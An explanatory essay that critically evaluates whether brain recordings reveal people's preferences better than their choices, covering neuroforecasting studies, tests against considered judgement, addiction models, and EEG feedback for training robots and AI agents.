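Bernheim adds that the relation between brain activity and choice need not be more stable than patterns in behaviour. A second brain system might normally be quiet but override the first whenever the first is about to produce behaviour unusual for the person. For example, a woman who never eats more than two desserts might be at a wedding buffet where the first system favours a third and the second stops her from taking it. Someone who had modelled only the first system would predict three desserts, while someone who knew only her habit would correctly predict that she stops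 at two.

Brain data could still help researchers choose between models that fit the same behaviour. Bernheim's example involves games in which each player tries to anticipate the other. A "level 1" player picks the best reply to an opponent he assumes will move at random. A "level 2" player picks the best reply to a level 1 player. Coricelli and Nagel found that people who reasoned more deeply in such games had more activity in the medial prefrontal cortex. If a man's moves so far fit both descriptions and his scan shows high activity there, it makes sense to give more weight to the level 2 prediction for his next game, though that prediction may be wrong. Bernheim concludes that only experience can show whether neural or behavioural models predict better in new situations.

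### Predictions that nobody can check

For some uses, such as valuing a coastline, nobody will ever make the choice being studied. According to Smith and colleagues, critics often object that if researchers never observe choices in the situation of interest, they can't verify that brain activity still predicts choice there.

Smith and colleagues call the objection misguided. Economists also extrapolate from ordinary choices to situations they cannot observe, so the problem comes from the application and not from the use of brain data. Suppose a relation between brain activity and choice has held across a wide range of situations, including some close to the one of interest, and many predictions based on it have come true. Smith and colleagues think it would then be reasonable to trust the relation where no check is possible. This requires an untestable assumption, but researchers can give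 reasons for it.

This is a good reply for predictions of choice, but nobody has met its condition for coastlines. Khaw and colleagues did not find the usual value signal for environmental proposals, which suggests that the relation may not hold where economists most want to use it.

The reply is less helpful for underlying preference, because a long record of correctly predicted choices doesn't show what a readout does when choice and preference differ. Smith and colleagues suggest that biological measures may predict choices better than people's own reports do because automatic processes outside awareness influence choices. If so, a readout might predict choices well because it picks up influences such as the pull of a bright packet, which the woman might not count as part of her preference.

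### Forecasting crowdfunding from 30 brains

Some studies report that brain activity predicted later behaviour better than choices did. In this field, called neuroforecasting, researchers scan a small group of people to forecast the behaviour of a much larger one. For *When Brain Beats Behavior*, Genevsky, Yoon and Knutson (2017) scanned 30 people while they considered 36 documentary films seeking money on the crowdfunding website Kickstarter. For each film, participants saw a picture for two seconds and a description for six, then decided whether to contribute from a 5-dollar allowance. The researchers picked one decision at random and carried it out with real money. Weeks later, 18 of the 36 films had reached their funding targets.

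The researchers then repeated the experiment with 32 other people and 36 other films. The table shows their models' accuracy on cases left out of training. "Behaviour" means participants' ratings and, for the two funding forecasts, their decisions.

| What the model predicted | Using behaviour | Using selected brain regions |
|---|---|---|
| Participants' own decisions | 86.4% | 57.8% |
| Funding on Kickstarter, first experiment | 52.9% | 59.1% |
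| Funding on Kickstarter, second experiment | 55.8% | 61.1% |

Ratings predicted participants' own decisions far better than brain activity did, and adding brain activity to the ratings lowered the score slightly, to 85.7 per cent. As in the snack experiment, participants gave the ratings after deciding and may have adjusted them to match their decisions. The brain data predicted funding on Kickstarter better than the ratings did. Activity in both the nucleus accumbens and the medial prefrontal cortex had predicted participants' own decisions, but only accumbens activity predicted Kickstarter funding.

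The advantage is small. With 36 films, 59.1 per cent is about 21 correct forecasts, three more than guessing would produce on average. In the second experiment, 22 of the 36 films missed their targets, so someone who predicted failure every time would also have been right 61.1 per cent of the time. Genevsky and colleagues describe balancing the two outcomes when predicting participants' own decisions, but not when forecasting funding.

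A regression with one data point per film gives stronger evidence for the accumbens (*p* = 0.029), and the second experiment produced a similar result. But the researchers chose which moments of brain activity to include by checking when activity differed between films that later succeeded and films that later failed. This is a form of double dipping, and it gives the brain data an advantage over the behavioural data. The second experiment avoids this problem only if the researchers reused the moments they had selected in the first.

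The participants' behaviour was also a weak benchmark. It forecast funding no better than chance, so a method could beat the choices of these 30 people and still forecast a market poorly. Picture type would have been a stronger benchmark. In the first experiment, ten of the 12 films advertised with a face reached their targets, compared with six of the 12 advertised with text and two of the 12 advertised with a place. Anyone who knew this pattern in advance could have forecast 26 of the 36 outcomes correctly, or 72 per cent. The accumbens result held when the researchers controlled for picture type, so the signal was not simply a response to faces.

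### Stock prices and failed replications

Bernheim mentions Rangel's suggestion that the brain states of a sample of traders at the start of a day might forecast short-term stock market movements. A sceptic could reply that anything affecting all traders must have a visible cause, such as a news report, which a forecaster could use instead. Bernheim answers that people's reactions to news depend on how it is presented and what they expected, so measuring the reactions might work better than tracking the news.

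Stallen, Borg and Knutson (2021), in *Brain Activity Foreshadows Stock Price Dynamics*, ran a similar test with people who were not professional traders. They showed 34 participants price charts of 14 real but unnamed stocks from 2015. For each of ten successive days on a chart, participants decided whether to bet a dollar that the price would rise the next day. Accumbens activity forecast the price even though participants' decisions did not, and activity in the anterior insula was higher before a price changed direction.

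The researchers then preregistered a second experiment with 39 new participants and 14 new stocks. The insula result replicated (*p* = 0.021), but the accumbens result did not (*p* = 0.96). A model that combined brain activity, decisions and past prices did not forecast significantly better than simpler models, including one that used only participants' decisions.

Stallen and colleagues also trained a model on each experiment and tested it on the other, using only the insula signal and the previous day's price movement. The model trained on the first experiment correctly predicted 58 per cent of price movements in the second (*p* = 0.07), and the model trained on the second correctly predicted 66 per cent in the first. The 58 per cent result is the fairer test, because the first experiment had already shown that the insula signal worked for its own stocks.

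Even a reliable forecast of this kind would provide little evidence about value. Stallen and colleagues link the insula to uncertainty and arousal, so its activity may have risen because a chart looked odd, whether or not the participant wanted the stock. A stock's price also depends on competition between traders and on news that no participant had seen.

The accumbens result has since reappeared in a different group, professional investors. *Brain activity of professional investors signals future stock performance* reports that they could not predict which of several investments would do well, but their accumbens activity was higher for the ones that did. Professionals may respond to information that amateurs miss, or one of the conflicting results may be due to chance. Researchers who can examine several brain regions, moments and outcomes have many opportunities to find a link by luck,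 and studies that find one are easier to publish. Registering a plan in advance, as Stallen and colleagues did, limits those opportunities but doesn't make studies that find no link easier to publish.

Larger datasets also help. *Brain activity explains message effectiveness*, co-written by Carolyn Yoon from the crowdfunding study, pools the raw data from 16 fMRI datasets, with 572 participants and 739 persuasive messages. It finds that brain activity associated with reward and social processing is related to how effective messages are. This makes it less likely that the whole field rests on lucky results from a few dozen films or songs, although pooling can't make up for unpublished failures that weren't included. The evidence is also about persuasion, and a message can be effective by changing what people want or by getting them to act against what they want.

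### When the scanned group is unlike the market

Why might brain activity forecast other people's choices when the scanned people's own choices don't? Genevsky, Tong and Knutson (2025), in *Neuroforecasting reveals generalizable components of choice*, propose that an option's value to a person has two parts:

value to the person = shared value + personal value

They suggest that the accumbens reflects an early emotional reaction, which people largely share, while the medial prefrontal cortex adds personal considerations. The choice depends on both. If the scanned group has unusual tastes, its choices will predict the market poorly, but the emotional reactions it shares with other people should still help predict it.

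To test this, the researchers reused scans of 32 people who had considered crowdfunding projects and 33 who had watched online videos. They then recruited two new groups online. In one, 2,956 people chose between pairs of the projects. In the other, 992 people saw the first 15 seconds of each of 32 videos and said whether they wanted to watch more. The researchers divided each online group into quarters by how closely its members matched the scanned group in age, sex, education and other characteristics.

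The table shows how strongly the scanned group's choices and accumbens activity were related to what each quarter chose. A coefficient of 0.5 means that an option one standard deviation higher on the predictor was half a standard deviation more popular with the internet group.

| Internet group | Scanned group's choices | Scanned group's accumbens activity |
|---|---|---|
| Projects, most similar quarter | 0.44 | 0.61 |
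| Projects, least similar quarter | 0.28 | 0.64 |
| Videos, most similar quarter | 0.07 | 0.47 |
| Videos, least similar quarter | −0.19 | 0.51 |

All four accumbens coefficients are statistically significant, but only the highest coefficient for choices is. Across the two experiments, forecasts from choices got worse as the internet group became less like the scanned group (*p* = 0.012), while forecasts from the accumbens did not change detectably. In the quarter of projects for which the two groups were most alike, choices alone explained 19 per cent of the variation in popularity, brain activity alone explained 21 per cent, and the two together explained 36 per cent.

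This study is better evidence than the one from 2017 in one respect, because Genevsky and colleagues averaged brain activity over a fixed four seconds and did not select moments by outcome. But they reused the original scans to forecast the new markets, so any peculiarity of those recordings remains. An unrepresentative sample can't fully explain the video results, since the scanned group's choices did not forecast even the choices of the people most like them.

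Other findings also fit the idea of a shared reaction: different people's accumbens responses to the same project or video resembled one another more than their medial prefrontal responses did. But the division between shared and personal signals may not be sharp. Veillette, Heald and colleagues note that researchers increasingly distinguish brain activity that predicts individuals from activity that predicts populations, yet in *Single-trial visually evoked potentials predict both individual choice and market outcomes*, they report that visually evoked potentials predicted both.

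### Why a better market forecast may be a worse measure of one person

If Genevsky and colleagues are right, a readout could forecast a market well because it leaves out what is distinctive about each person. Suppose three snacks have the following values for a woman:

| Snack | Shared value | Personal value | Value to her |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chocolate | 6 | −2 | 4 |
| Crisps | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Nuts | 2 | +5 | 7 |

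Consumers may on the whole value chocolate above crisps and crisps above nuts, while one shopper has the opposite preferences. If personal values average out across the population, chocolate will sell best, followed by crisps and then nuts. A readout of shared value will forecast this order correctly but get her preference wrong in every pair. Her own choices will match her preferences, so they will mispredict the market. Although the readout would pick the snack she likes least, it would look like the better measure if the two were judged by their market forecasts.

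Neuroforecasting studies compare how well a small group's brain activity and the same group's choices predict what other people do, so they don't show that a brain signal tracks a person's preference better than her choices do. In the 2017 study, brain data were much worse than participants' ratings at predicting their own decisions.

These studies still use behaviour as the criterion, and crowds can make mistakes too. Genevsky and colleagues cite research on online requests for small loans, in which requests with a positive facial expression raised accumbens activity and attracted more lenders. Some lenders might say, if asked, that they meant to judge the loans on need or the chance of repayment. For them, the smile caused an error, and a readout that responded to the smile would correctly forecast that error.

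### A transfer test for individuals

To find out whether a readout tracks a person's preference better than her earlier choices do, experimenters need to predict her own choices in a setting where a known source of error is absent. They could do this in four steps:

1. They put one snack in each of many pairs, picked at random, in a bright packet and the other in a plain one. They scan the woman while she looks at the snacks one at a time.
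2. On the same day, she chooses a snack from each pair. The experimenters train the decoder on half the pairs, then record its predictions for the other half. No snack appears in both halves.
3. On later days, she chooses again from the second half of the pairs in two settings. In one, the snacks are in identical plain boxes with their names on, and she has plenty of time. In the other, the original packets are back.
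4. The experimenters compare the readout's predictions with those from her earlier choices.

The table shows the expected results if the packets make her choose wrongly in 20 per cent of pairs and she makes no other errors. It compares two imaginary readouts, one that identifies her preferred snack 90 per cent of the time and one that identifies the snack she chose on the first day equally often. Each readout's errors are independent of the packets' effect.

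| Predictor | Later choices from plain boxes | Later choices with packets |
|---|---|---|
| Her earlier choices | 80% | 100% |
| Readout that tracks her preference | 90% | 74% |
| Readout that tracks her choices | 74% | 90% |

A readout that tracks her preference should predict her new choices better than her earlier choices do when the packets are gone, and worse when the packets return. The second result matters as much as the first, because a readout that did equally well in both settings might have done better for a reason unrelated to packets. For example, it might have reflected that she was growing tired of certain snacks.

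The readout should also have to predict better than the best behavioural forecast. That forecast would use her ratings and response times, and could also use a second set of choices made with the packets swapped, which would reveal much of the bias without a scanner. A readout would be most useful where the packets could not be swapped.

Only the pairs in which the readout and a participant's earlier choice disagree can show which is more accurate. If the readout is right in 60 per cent of these pairs, the experimenters would need about 190 of them for an 80 per cent chance of detecting its advantage at the usual 5 per cent significance level. They would need more if errors cluster within people. Collecting that many is feasible with a few dozen participants.

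Accuracy is the harder problem. If a readout identified the preferred snack 61 per cent of the time, about the snack decoder's success rate, and her choices were right 80 per cent of the time, the readout would be right in only 28 per cent of the disagreements. It would be more accurate than choice only where people chose correctly less than 61 per cent of the time.

This test still uses choices as the criterion, but the experimenters have a reason, independent of the readout, to trust the choices from plain boxes. They assigned the packets at random, so a packet's colour is unrelated to the snack inside. They could run similar tests for other suspected errors, for example by moving the nearest snack further away or removing a time limit. But a false belief, such as thinking the nuts will make her ill, would affect her choices in every setting, so none of these tests would reveal it.

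## Testing a readout against considered judgement

Learning the truth may expose a person's false belief when no change of setting can. Suppose a woman has been refusing nuts because she thinks they make her ill, and an allergy test shows that they are safe for her. After thinking about it for a few days, she overrules her earlier choice of crisps and says she would rather have had the nuts.

A person's considered judgement is what she endorses once she has the facts and has had time to reflect. It offers another way out of the circularity problem, because experimenters can compare both the readout and her original choices with it. If the readout agrees with her considered judgement more often than her original choices do, it is the better guide by her own standard, rather than by an expert's view of what is good for her.

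### How the test would work

The experimenters would proceed in four steps:

1. They scan the woman while she looks at snacks one at a time. A decoder trained on other snacks predicts which one she prefers in each of 200 pairs.
2. She chooses a snack from each pair at her normal speed.
3. They tell her what the snacks contain, let her taste any she doesn't know, and give her a few days to think.
4. She says which snack in each pair she now endorses. They give her one of the snacks she picked, so that her answers have consequences.

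The table shows some invented results.

| | Judgement confirms her choice | Judgement reverses her choice |
|---|---|---|
| Readout agreed with her choice | 120 | 10 |
| Readout disagreed with her choice | 30 | 40 |

Her judgement matches her choice in 150 pairs (120 + 30) and the readout in 160 (120 + 40). The readout's lead comes entirely from the 70 pairs where it differed from her choice. Her judgement matched the readout in 40 of these and her choice in 30, but 70 coin tosses would split at least that unevenly more than a quarter of the time. The experimenters would need more participants.

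The same results support a more modest use of the readout, to identify the choices most worth reconsidering. She reversed 57 per cent of the choices that conflicted with the readout, but only 8 per cent of the others. If she had reversed only 25 of the 70 conflicting choices, her original choices would have been a better guide than the readout, but the readout would still have been useful for this purpose.

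A readout recorded before a person learns the facts will probably reflect her false beliefs. It can systematically match her considered judgement better than her choice does only where she already had the information she needed to choose well, but chose badly because of haste or bright packaging.

The experimenters therefore need a group that gets the same time to reflect but no new information. If the readout detects mistakes made in haste, its advantage should appear in this group too. They also need a group that chooses again at normal speed, because some reversals are random and a readout can predict those just by being less noisy than a single choice. If the readout's advantage is no bigger in the group that reflected than in the group that only chose again, the experiment has shown nothing beyond what the repeat-choice test shows.

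Neither the participants nor the people who question them should know what the readout predicted. The volunteers in the public goods experiment by Krajbich and colleagues overestimated the decoder's accuracy, and someone who trusts a scanner too much may change her mind because the readout differed from her own judgement.

Smith et al., Webb et al., and Rouse et al. all scored their decoders against ordinary choices, so their accuracy figures don't show how well those decoders would match a considered judgement.

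### Setting choices aside

Bernheim and Antonio Rangel want to use neural evidence to decide which choices deserve weight, not to measure value. They rank one option above another for a person only if she never chooses the second when both are available. If she sometimes chooses each, they leave the pair unranked. The ranking may have many gaps, but it never contains a cycle.

They can fill some of the gaps by setting aside choices that a person made without properly taking in the facts. Suppose a carer has to order lunch for a man who has sometimes chosen curry and sometimes soup, but always chose soup when he knew that the curry contained chilli. She should clearly ignore the days when the menu didn't mention chilli. Bernheim argues that she should also ignore the days when the menu mentioned it but he skipped that line, or read it and forgot. Similarly, if she should disregard his choice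 when the menu wrongly described the curry as mild, she should also disregard it when he misread an accurate menu. In both cases, he thought he was choosing a milder dish than the one she would be ordering.

Studies of attention, memory, forecasting and learning could help identify such choices. Because this evidence concerns whether the man took in a fact, not how much he likes curry, researchers don't have to calibrate it on the choices they want to correct, which removes much of the circularity.

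But researchers still have to decide which facts he should have taken in. A man who ignores the calorie count may have overlooked it or may not care, and a scan that shows no response to the number is consistent with either explanation. The method also needs some well-informed choices. If he had misread the menu every time, setting those choices aside would leave nothing to guide the carer. If he understood the menu and always took the curry, Bernheim would not let a neural measure overrule him.

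### The drinker who would bind himself

Bernheim and Rangel applied this approach to addiction in *Addiction and Cue-Triggered Decision Processes* (2004). They assume that addicts often take the drug by mistake, that past use makes addicts sensitive to cues that trigger the mistake, and that addicts know this and try to manage it.

The behaviour of addicts gives some support to these assumptions. *From neuroscience to public policy* (Bernheim and Rangel, 2005) reports that 70 per cent of American smokers in 2000 said they wanted to quit completely, and 41 per cent stopped for at least a day, but only 4.7 per cent lasted more than three months. Some addicts check themselves into locked clinics, and some alcoholics take disulfiram, which makes them feel very unwell if they drink. These steps only remove options or make them worse, which makes little sense for someone who always chooses what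 he wants.

Bernheim's example is a recovering alcoholic who drinks whenever he socializes with drinkers, but at other times would choose to commit himself to not drinking with them. Both choices concern the same drinks in the same company, so they conflict, and his behaviour alone doesn't show which one to trust. He may judge better when sober, or he may have forgotten how much he enjoys an evening out.

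Bernheim and Rangel use neuroscience to break the tie. They argue that the brain has a simple system for forecasting rewards from cues, which learns from surprises, meaning differences between the reward and the forecast. A basic version of the rule is

new forecast = old forecast + ½ × surprise

If a snack is worth 10, the forecast approaches 10 and the surprises die away. Addictive drugs, however, directly stimulate the brain activity that signals a surprise, even when the experience is no better than expected. Suppose a drug is also worth 10 but always produces a surprise of at least 4:

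| Forecast after | 1 use | 2 uses | 3 uses | 4 uses | 5 uses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snack | 5 | 7.5 | 8.8 | 9.4 | 9.7 |
| Drug | 5 | 7.5 | 9.5 | 11.5 | 13.5 |

The drug's forecast value soon exceeds its true value and keeps rising. When the alcoholic sees his friends drinking, he acts on this exaggerated forecast, so Bernheim and Rangel disregard that choice and respect his wish to be kept from drinking. His friends' company might also make the drink more enjoyable, but Bernheim replies that the man presumably considered this when he asked to be kept from drinking. However, a sober man may misjudge an evening with his friends, just as Kang and Camerer's participants seem to have underestimated their disgust when they only imagined eating unpleasant food.

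The neural premise is less secure than Bernheim and Rangel suggested in 2005, when they described a "growing consensus". There is good evidence that cues matter. In research they cite, American soldiers addicted to heroin or opium at the end of the Vietnam War relapsed much less often than other young male addicts, plausibly because home had fewer reminders of the drug. But the soldiers' lower relapse rate doesn't show that cues produce a false forecast.

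Leigh Panlilio and colleagues tested the forecasting claim on rats in 2007. Some of the rats first learned that a tone accompanied each dose of cocaine. Then all the rats received cocaine with the tone and a light together. With ordinary rewards, an animal that already expects the reward from the tone learns little about the light, because the reward doesn't surprise it. If cocaine always caused a surprise, the rats trained on the tone should still have learned about the light. They did not, which suggests that the surprise had faded. This result counts against the version of the theory in which the forecast never becomes accurate, though a single experiment on rats can't show that human addicts forecast accurately.

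There are also rival explanations of addiction. On Robinson and Berridge's theory, a cue can make the man want a drink more without making him expect more pleasure from it. Ainslie (2010), in *The Core Process in Addictions and Other Impulses*, describes three mechanisms that compete to explain temporary preferences for inferior options. One is conditioned appetite, and another is hyperbolic discounting, in which the value of a reward falls steeply over short delays and more gently over long ones. A standard formula is

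value now = amount / (1 + *k* × delay)

If *k* is 0.5 and delays are in years, 50 dollars today is worth 50 and 100 dollars in three years is worth 40, so a person takes the 50. If both payments are six years further away, they are worth 12.5 and about 18, so she prefers the 100. *Picoeconomics of Addiction* (2018) reports that many people answer hypothetical questions this way. They still do so when both payments come a month later, so excitement about immediate money is an unlikely cause.

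If the drinker changes his mind for this reason, he is giving extra weight to a drink that is close at hand, not misjudging a fact. Bernheim and Rangel's reason for setting his choice aside then no longer applies. One could still side with his sober judgement, but on the moral ground that people should be able to make binding plans.

### Do people correct themselves?

In 1952, the statistician Leonard Savage found that he had broken one of his own rules of rational choice. He preferred 500,000 dollars for certain to a gamble with a 10 per cent chance of 2.5 million, an 89 per cent chance of 500,000 and a 1 per cent chance of nothing. But he also preferred a 10 per cent chance of 2.5 million to an 11 per cent chance of 500,000.

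Savage then imagined a draw from 100 numbered tickets. In each problem, tickets 12 to 100 pay the same whichever option he takes. On the other 11, both problems offer the same choice, between 500,000 dollars on any of them and a gamble that pays nothing on ticket 1 and 2.5 million on tickets 2 to 11. Since his choice affects the payoff only on those 11 tickets, he decided he should make the same choice in both problems. He reversed his preference in the second problem and described this as correcting an error.

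Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, tested whether other people do the same. They used simple pictures to show six standard axioms of choice, including transitivity, to 110 participants, mostly students. For each axiom, participants decided whether to have a choice made for them according to it, with real money at stake. They then chose between lotteries in problems that often lead people to violate the axioms. Finally, they saw each conflict between an axiom they had accepted and their own choices. They could change the choices, drop the axiom, do both or leave the conflict alone.

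Nielsen and Rehbeck included reversed versions of the axioms to find out whether people would adopt any rule an experimenter showed them. The reverse of transitivity, for example, was "if you choose A over B and B over C, you choose C over A". Participants accepted about 85 per cent of the standard axioms and 11 per cent of the reversed ones. Those who accepted an axiom were not significantly less likely to break it.

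| Response to a conflict | Standard axioms (468 conflicts) | Reversed axioms (124 conflicts) |
|---|---|---|
| Changed the choices to fit the rule | 47% | 20% |
| Dropped the rule and kept the choices | 13% | 35% |
| Left the conflict | 37% | 33% |
| Made other changes | 3% | 11% |

Many participants thus treated their choices as mistakes, and the results for the reversed axioms suggest that they weren't just obeying the experimenter. However, in *Reconsidering mistakes*, Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026) reanalysed the data one axiom at a time and found a clear difference between the standard and reversed versions for only two of the six, transitivity and the independence of irrelevant alternatives. The latter requires someone who picks A from A, B and C to also pick A from A and B. They repeated the experiment for this axiom online with 451 people and found the difference again, though it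 was smaller.

For some of the other axioms, the lack of a difference may only reflect too little data. For example, participants changed their choices in 79 per cent of conflicts with the consistency axiom, but there were just seven conflicts with its reversed version. The evidence is better for the independence axiom, the one closest to Savage's problem. In a larger online experiment by Nielsen and Rehbeck, people changed their choices to fit this axiom in 31 per cent of conflicts, and the rate was the same for its reversed version.

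The unresolved conflicts supply no considered judgement to score a readout against. Participants may have left some of them unresolved because they were tired. In a version of the experiment where participants had to pay a dollar to reject a rule, they left 33 per cent of their first conflicts unresolved and 65 per cent of their last. An experimenter who wants judgements on 200 pairs of snacks should spread them over several sessions.

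### When a different prompt gives a different verdict

In *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026) changed the procedure and reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They left out the reversed axioms, which they thought made the standard ones look good by comparison, and described the axioms as "choice assistants" instead of rules. They let participants revisit all their choices, not just those that broke an axiom they had accepted. They also used lotteries that gave people a reason to break the axioms.

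In one problem, a number from 1 to 100 determines the prize. Lottery A gives a 20 per cent chance of 30 euros and a 42 per cent chance of 9 euros. Lottery B gives the same chance of 30 euros but only a 38 per cent chance of 9 euros, so A seems plainly better. Someone might still deliberately choose B because, if the number is above 80, B pays 30 euros and A pays nothing, and they expect to regret missing that prize.

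The main analysis covered 237 people and four axioms, which gives 948 pairs of person and axiom. In about 240 of these, the person had broken the axiom and gave final answers clear enough to classify. Herweg and colleagues counted a violation as a mistake if the person ended up accepting the axiom and changing their choices to fit it, and as intentional if they rejected the axiom and kept breaking it. Of these violations, 70 per cent were intentional and 30 per cent were mistakes.

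Part of the difference comes from whom the researchers counted. Nielsen and Rehbeck didn't let people revise their choices if they had never accepted the axiom they broke, although these people may well have meant to break it. But this can't explain the whole gap. By Bayle and colleagues' figures, there were about 69 such violations. Even if all of them were intentional, adding the 59 cases in which people dropped the axiom makes 128, still far fewer than the 218 in which people changed their choices. The rest of the gap must come from differences in the participants, the lotteries, the axioms or how the experimenters prompted people to reflect.

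Herweg and colleagues also describe experiments in which Humphrey and Kruse gave people arguments against their earlier choices, and many still violated the axiom. But when researchers let people revisit their choices without arguing for any axiom, the choices usually moved closer to standard theory.

Because of these disagreements, a readout could match considered judgement better than a person's choices do under one prompt and worse under another. The experimenters should choose at least two prompts before they see any results, and report the scores for each prompt separately. If the readout does better than the choices under prompts that push people in different directions, its success is unlikely to be due to the wording. The experimenters can also analyse separately the pairs where all the prompts lead to the same judgement, since those are the clearest cases of a considered preference.

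### Confidence as a cheaper warning

People often know which of their choices are unreliable. One participant in the online experiment told Nielsen and Rehbeck that the choices that conflicted with the rule had been the hardest to make, and that the participant had switched all of them.

In 2016, Tomas Folke and colleagues asked people to choose between snacks, rate their confidence in each choice, and later choose from the same pairs again. People were more likely to change their minds about choices in which they had been less confident, especially if their confidence ratings were generally good at distinguishing better choices from worse ones. Experimenters should therefore collect confidence ratings with the first choices and test whether a readout improves on those ratings as a predictor of changes of mind.

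Confidence may also explain a readout's apparent success. In 2013, Benedetto De Martino and colleagues found that activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex reflected people's confidence in a choice as well as the difference in value between the options. A decoder that uses this region might therefore predict which choices people will reverse by detecting their doubt rather than a preference for the option they rejected.

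A person's doubt about a choice is rarely enough reason to overrule it. Someone who is completely unsure and picks at random will reverse about half her choices when she picks again, so her first choice is as good a guess as its opposite. A readout predicts her later choices better than her first ones do only if she reverses more than half of the choices it disagrees with. In the invented results, she reversed 40 of those 70 choices. If she had also been unsure about most of the 70, her doubt would explain why the reversals clustered there, but not why she reversed more than half.

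### The authority of the later judgement

A considered judgement is just more behaviour, as a critic may object, but that doesn't establish the fourth premise of the circularity argument, which is that no further evidence can show whether the readout or the choice is wrong. A judgement made with better information and more time is further evidence if there is some reason to trust it more than the choice. The reason is obvious when the woman learns that nuts are safe for her, but weaker when she has only had longer to think, because she may talk herself into the snack she thinks she ought to like.

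A person may also defend what she has already chosen. In 2010, Lars Hall and colleagues invited shoppers to taste two jams or smell two teas and pick the one they preferred. They secretly switched the samples, then asked the shoppers to try their choice again and explain it. Shoppers noticed no more than a third of the switches, and otherwise gave reasons for preferring the sample they had turned down. People can evidently give reasons for choices they never made, so a confident explanation doesn't show that a judgement is sound.

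In a test of a readout, this tendency biases considered judgement towards the original choice, and so does any change in preference caused by choosing. If the readout still matches that judgement better than the original choice does, it does so despite the bias. Experimenters can measure the bias by having some participants skip the first choice and go straight to information and reflection. If those participants endorse different snacks, the first choice has influenced the judgement meant to check it.

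A more basic objection is that there may be no settled preference for reflection to uncover. In *Preference Purification and the Inner Rational Agent* (2016), Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden argue that economists who try to remove the errors from people's choices imagine a perfectly rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell, and that psychology gives no support for such an agent. Suppose a woman takes cake when it is at the front of a canteen counter and fruit when the fruit is there. She knows what both are, and feels more like eating whichever she sees first. Someone with the same feelings and flawless reasoning might do the same, so it is hard to say what mistake she has made.

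This is a serious problem for anyone who claims to have found her true preference, but the test doesn't require her to have one. It measures what she endorses under stated conditions, and she can say herself whether she would rather follow that judgement than her first choice. She very likely would with the nuts, but with the cake she may say that both choices were fine. In that case there is no error for a readout to correct, and the experimenters should leave the pair out. The readout is then a forecast of what she would endorse under those conditions, and her judgement may change if the conditions do.

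Sugden (2020) defends Savage's reasoning against a philosophical criticism, but denies it shows that behavioural scientists can identify and counteract other people's errors. Savage changed his own mind, for reasons he accepted. If an experimenter uses a readout to replace a choice that a participant has never reconsidered, he corrects her choice for her, even if the readout has matched her judgement in other pairs. He could instead show her the readout and ask whether she wants to reconsider. She would still make the decision, but her answer could no longer help validate the readout, because she would have seen its prediction.

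## Judging neural feedback for training AI systems

Some researchers want to use brain recordings to teach AI systems what people want. In the usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people say which of two outputs they prefer, and developers fit a reward model to predict these preferences. They then train the AI system to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. Neural feedback would replace or supplement the stated preferences with scores decoded from brain recordings.

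Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) read 94 papers on aligning AI systems with human values for *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*. Most didn't define values and relied heavily on preferences as a stand-in. Donoso (2026) argues in *A New Strategy for Artificial Intelligence* that brain data could help because ratings capture only part of how people value things. Everything a person says or does originates in her brain, so recordings might contain information that her behaviour leaves out. Even if they do, someone still has to work out what that information means, which usually requires labels.

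Donoso, who works at a neurotechnology company, offers a theory but no experiment. The experiments so far mostly involve robots and simple games. To judge an experiment, we need to know what the neural signal is supposed to track, what the researchers scored it against, and whether they compared it with asking the person.

### Error-related potentials

The older line of work uses the error-related potential, a brief change in a person's EEG when they notice a mistake. *Error-Related Potentials in Reinforcement Learning-Based Brain-Machine Interfaces* explains its appeal. A program that learns by trial and error needs a reward for each action, and designing a good reward can take expert knowledge. If an observer's brain reacts to mistakes automatically, the program can use that reaction as a penalty.

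In *Intrinsic interactive reinforcement learning*, Kim, Kirchner and colleagues (2017) used the signal to teach a robot which action to perform for each human gesture. In a simulation with seven people, their decoder detected errors with a balanced accuracy of 91 per cent, which was enough for the robot to learn.

Xu, Agarwal and colleagues (2020), in *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning using EEG-based Implicit Human Feedback*, recorded the EEG of five people as they watched a program play three grid games, including a maze. The EEG signal was supposed to show when the program had made a wrong move, and the researchers scored it against the program's actual mistakes. A decoder trained on one game also worked on others, and the feedback made the program learn up to 2.25 times as fast.

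Xu and colleagues compared EEG with labels given by key press. Online workers watched a maze program and pressed one key for a correct move and another for a wrong one. With 1.5 seconds between moves, the workers identified 74 per cent of correct moves and 53 per cent of wrong ones, even after the researchers dropped people who had labelled fewer than half the moves. With half a second between moves, they identified only 22 per cent of the wrong ones. Xu and colleagues conclude that EEG provides more accurate labels.

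But the key presses and the EEG came from different people, and the workers pressing keys were right only about 70 per cent of the time at the slowest speed. Pressing "correct" every time would have been more accurate, because the program moved correctly 80 per cent of the time. Most workers said they needed at least 1.5 seconds to label every move. A fairer test would show the same people the same moves and give them time to answer. EEG might still be the better choice when people have no time to answer or cannot press a key.

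Kim, Shin and Lee (2025), in *Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, trained a simulated robot arm to move a can past obstacles. They claim that EEG can convey people's unspoken preferences, such as keeping well clear of objects. Late in training, the arm succeeded in 39 per cent of attempts with EEG feedback, 54 per cent with detailed hand-designed rewards, and none when the only feedback was a reward for finishing and a penalty for collisions. *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via Error-Related Human Brain Signals* (2025) also reports faster learning with brain signals than with such sparse rewards.

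These results show that the signal can help a robot arm learn a task, but not that the signal conveys preferences. Kim and colleagues scored the arm on success, collisions and closeness to an expert path they had defined in advance. The EEG came from 12 people who had watched a different robot in an earlier experiment, so none of them had reacted to this arm's movements. Kim and colleagues don't explain how they matched the recordings to those movements. If they used a rule to decide when the arm had made an error and then replayed an error recording, the preference came from the rule.

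They also say the arm trained on EEG took less direct paths than the one trained on hand-designed rewards because it was following the user's preferences. However, the arm trained on sparse rewards took equally indirect paths without any EEG. To test the claim, the researchers would have to show people the paths and ask which they preferred.

### Decoding an agent's performance from blood oxygen

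A group at Tufts University uses functional near-infrared spectroscopy (fNIRS) instead. A headband shines infrared light through the forehead to measure blood oxygen in the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain. Like fMRI, it detects a response that lags several seconds behind nerve cell activity, but the person can sit at a desk.

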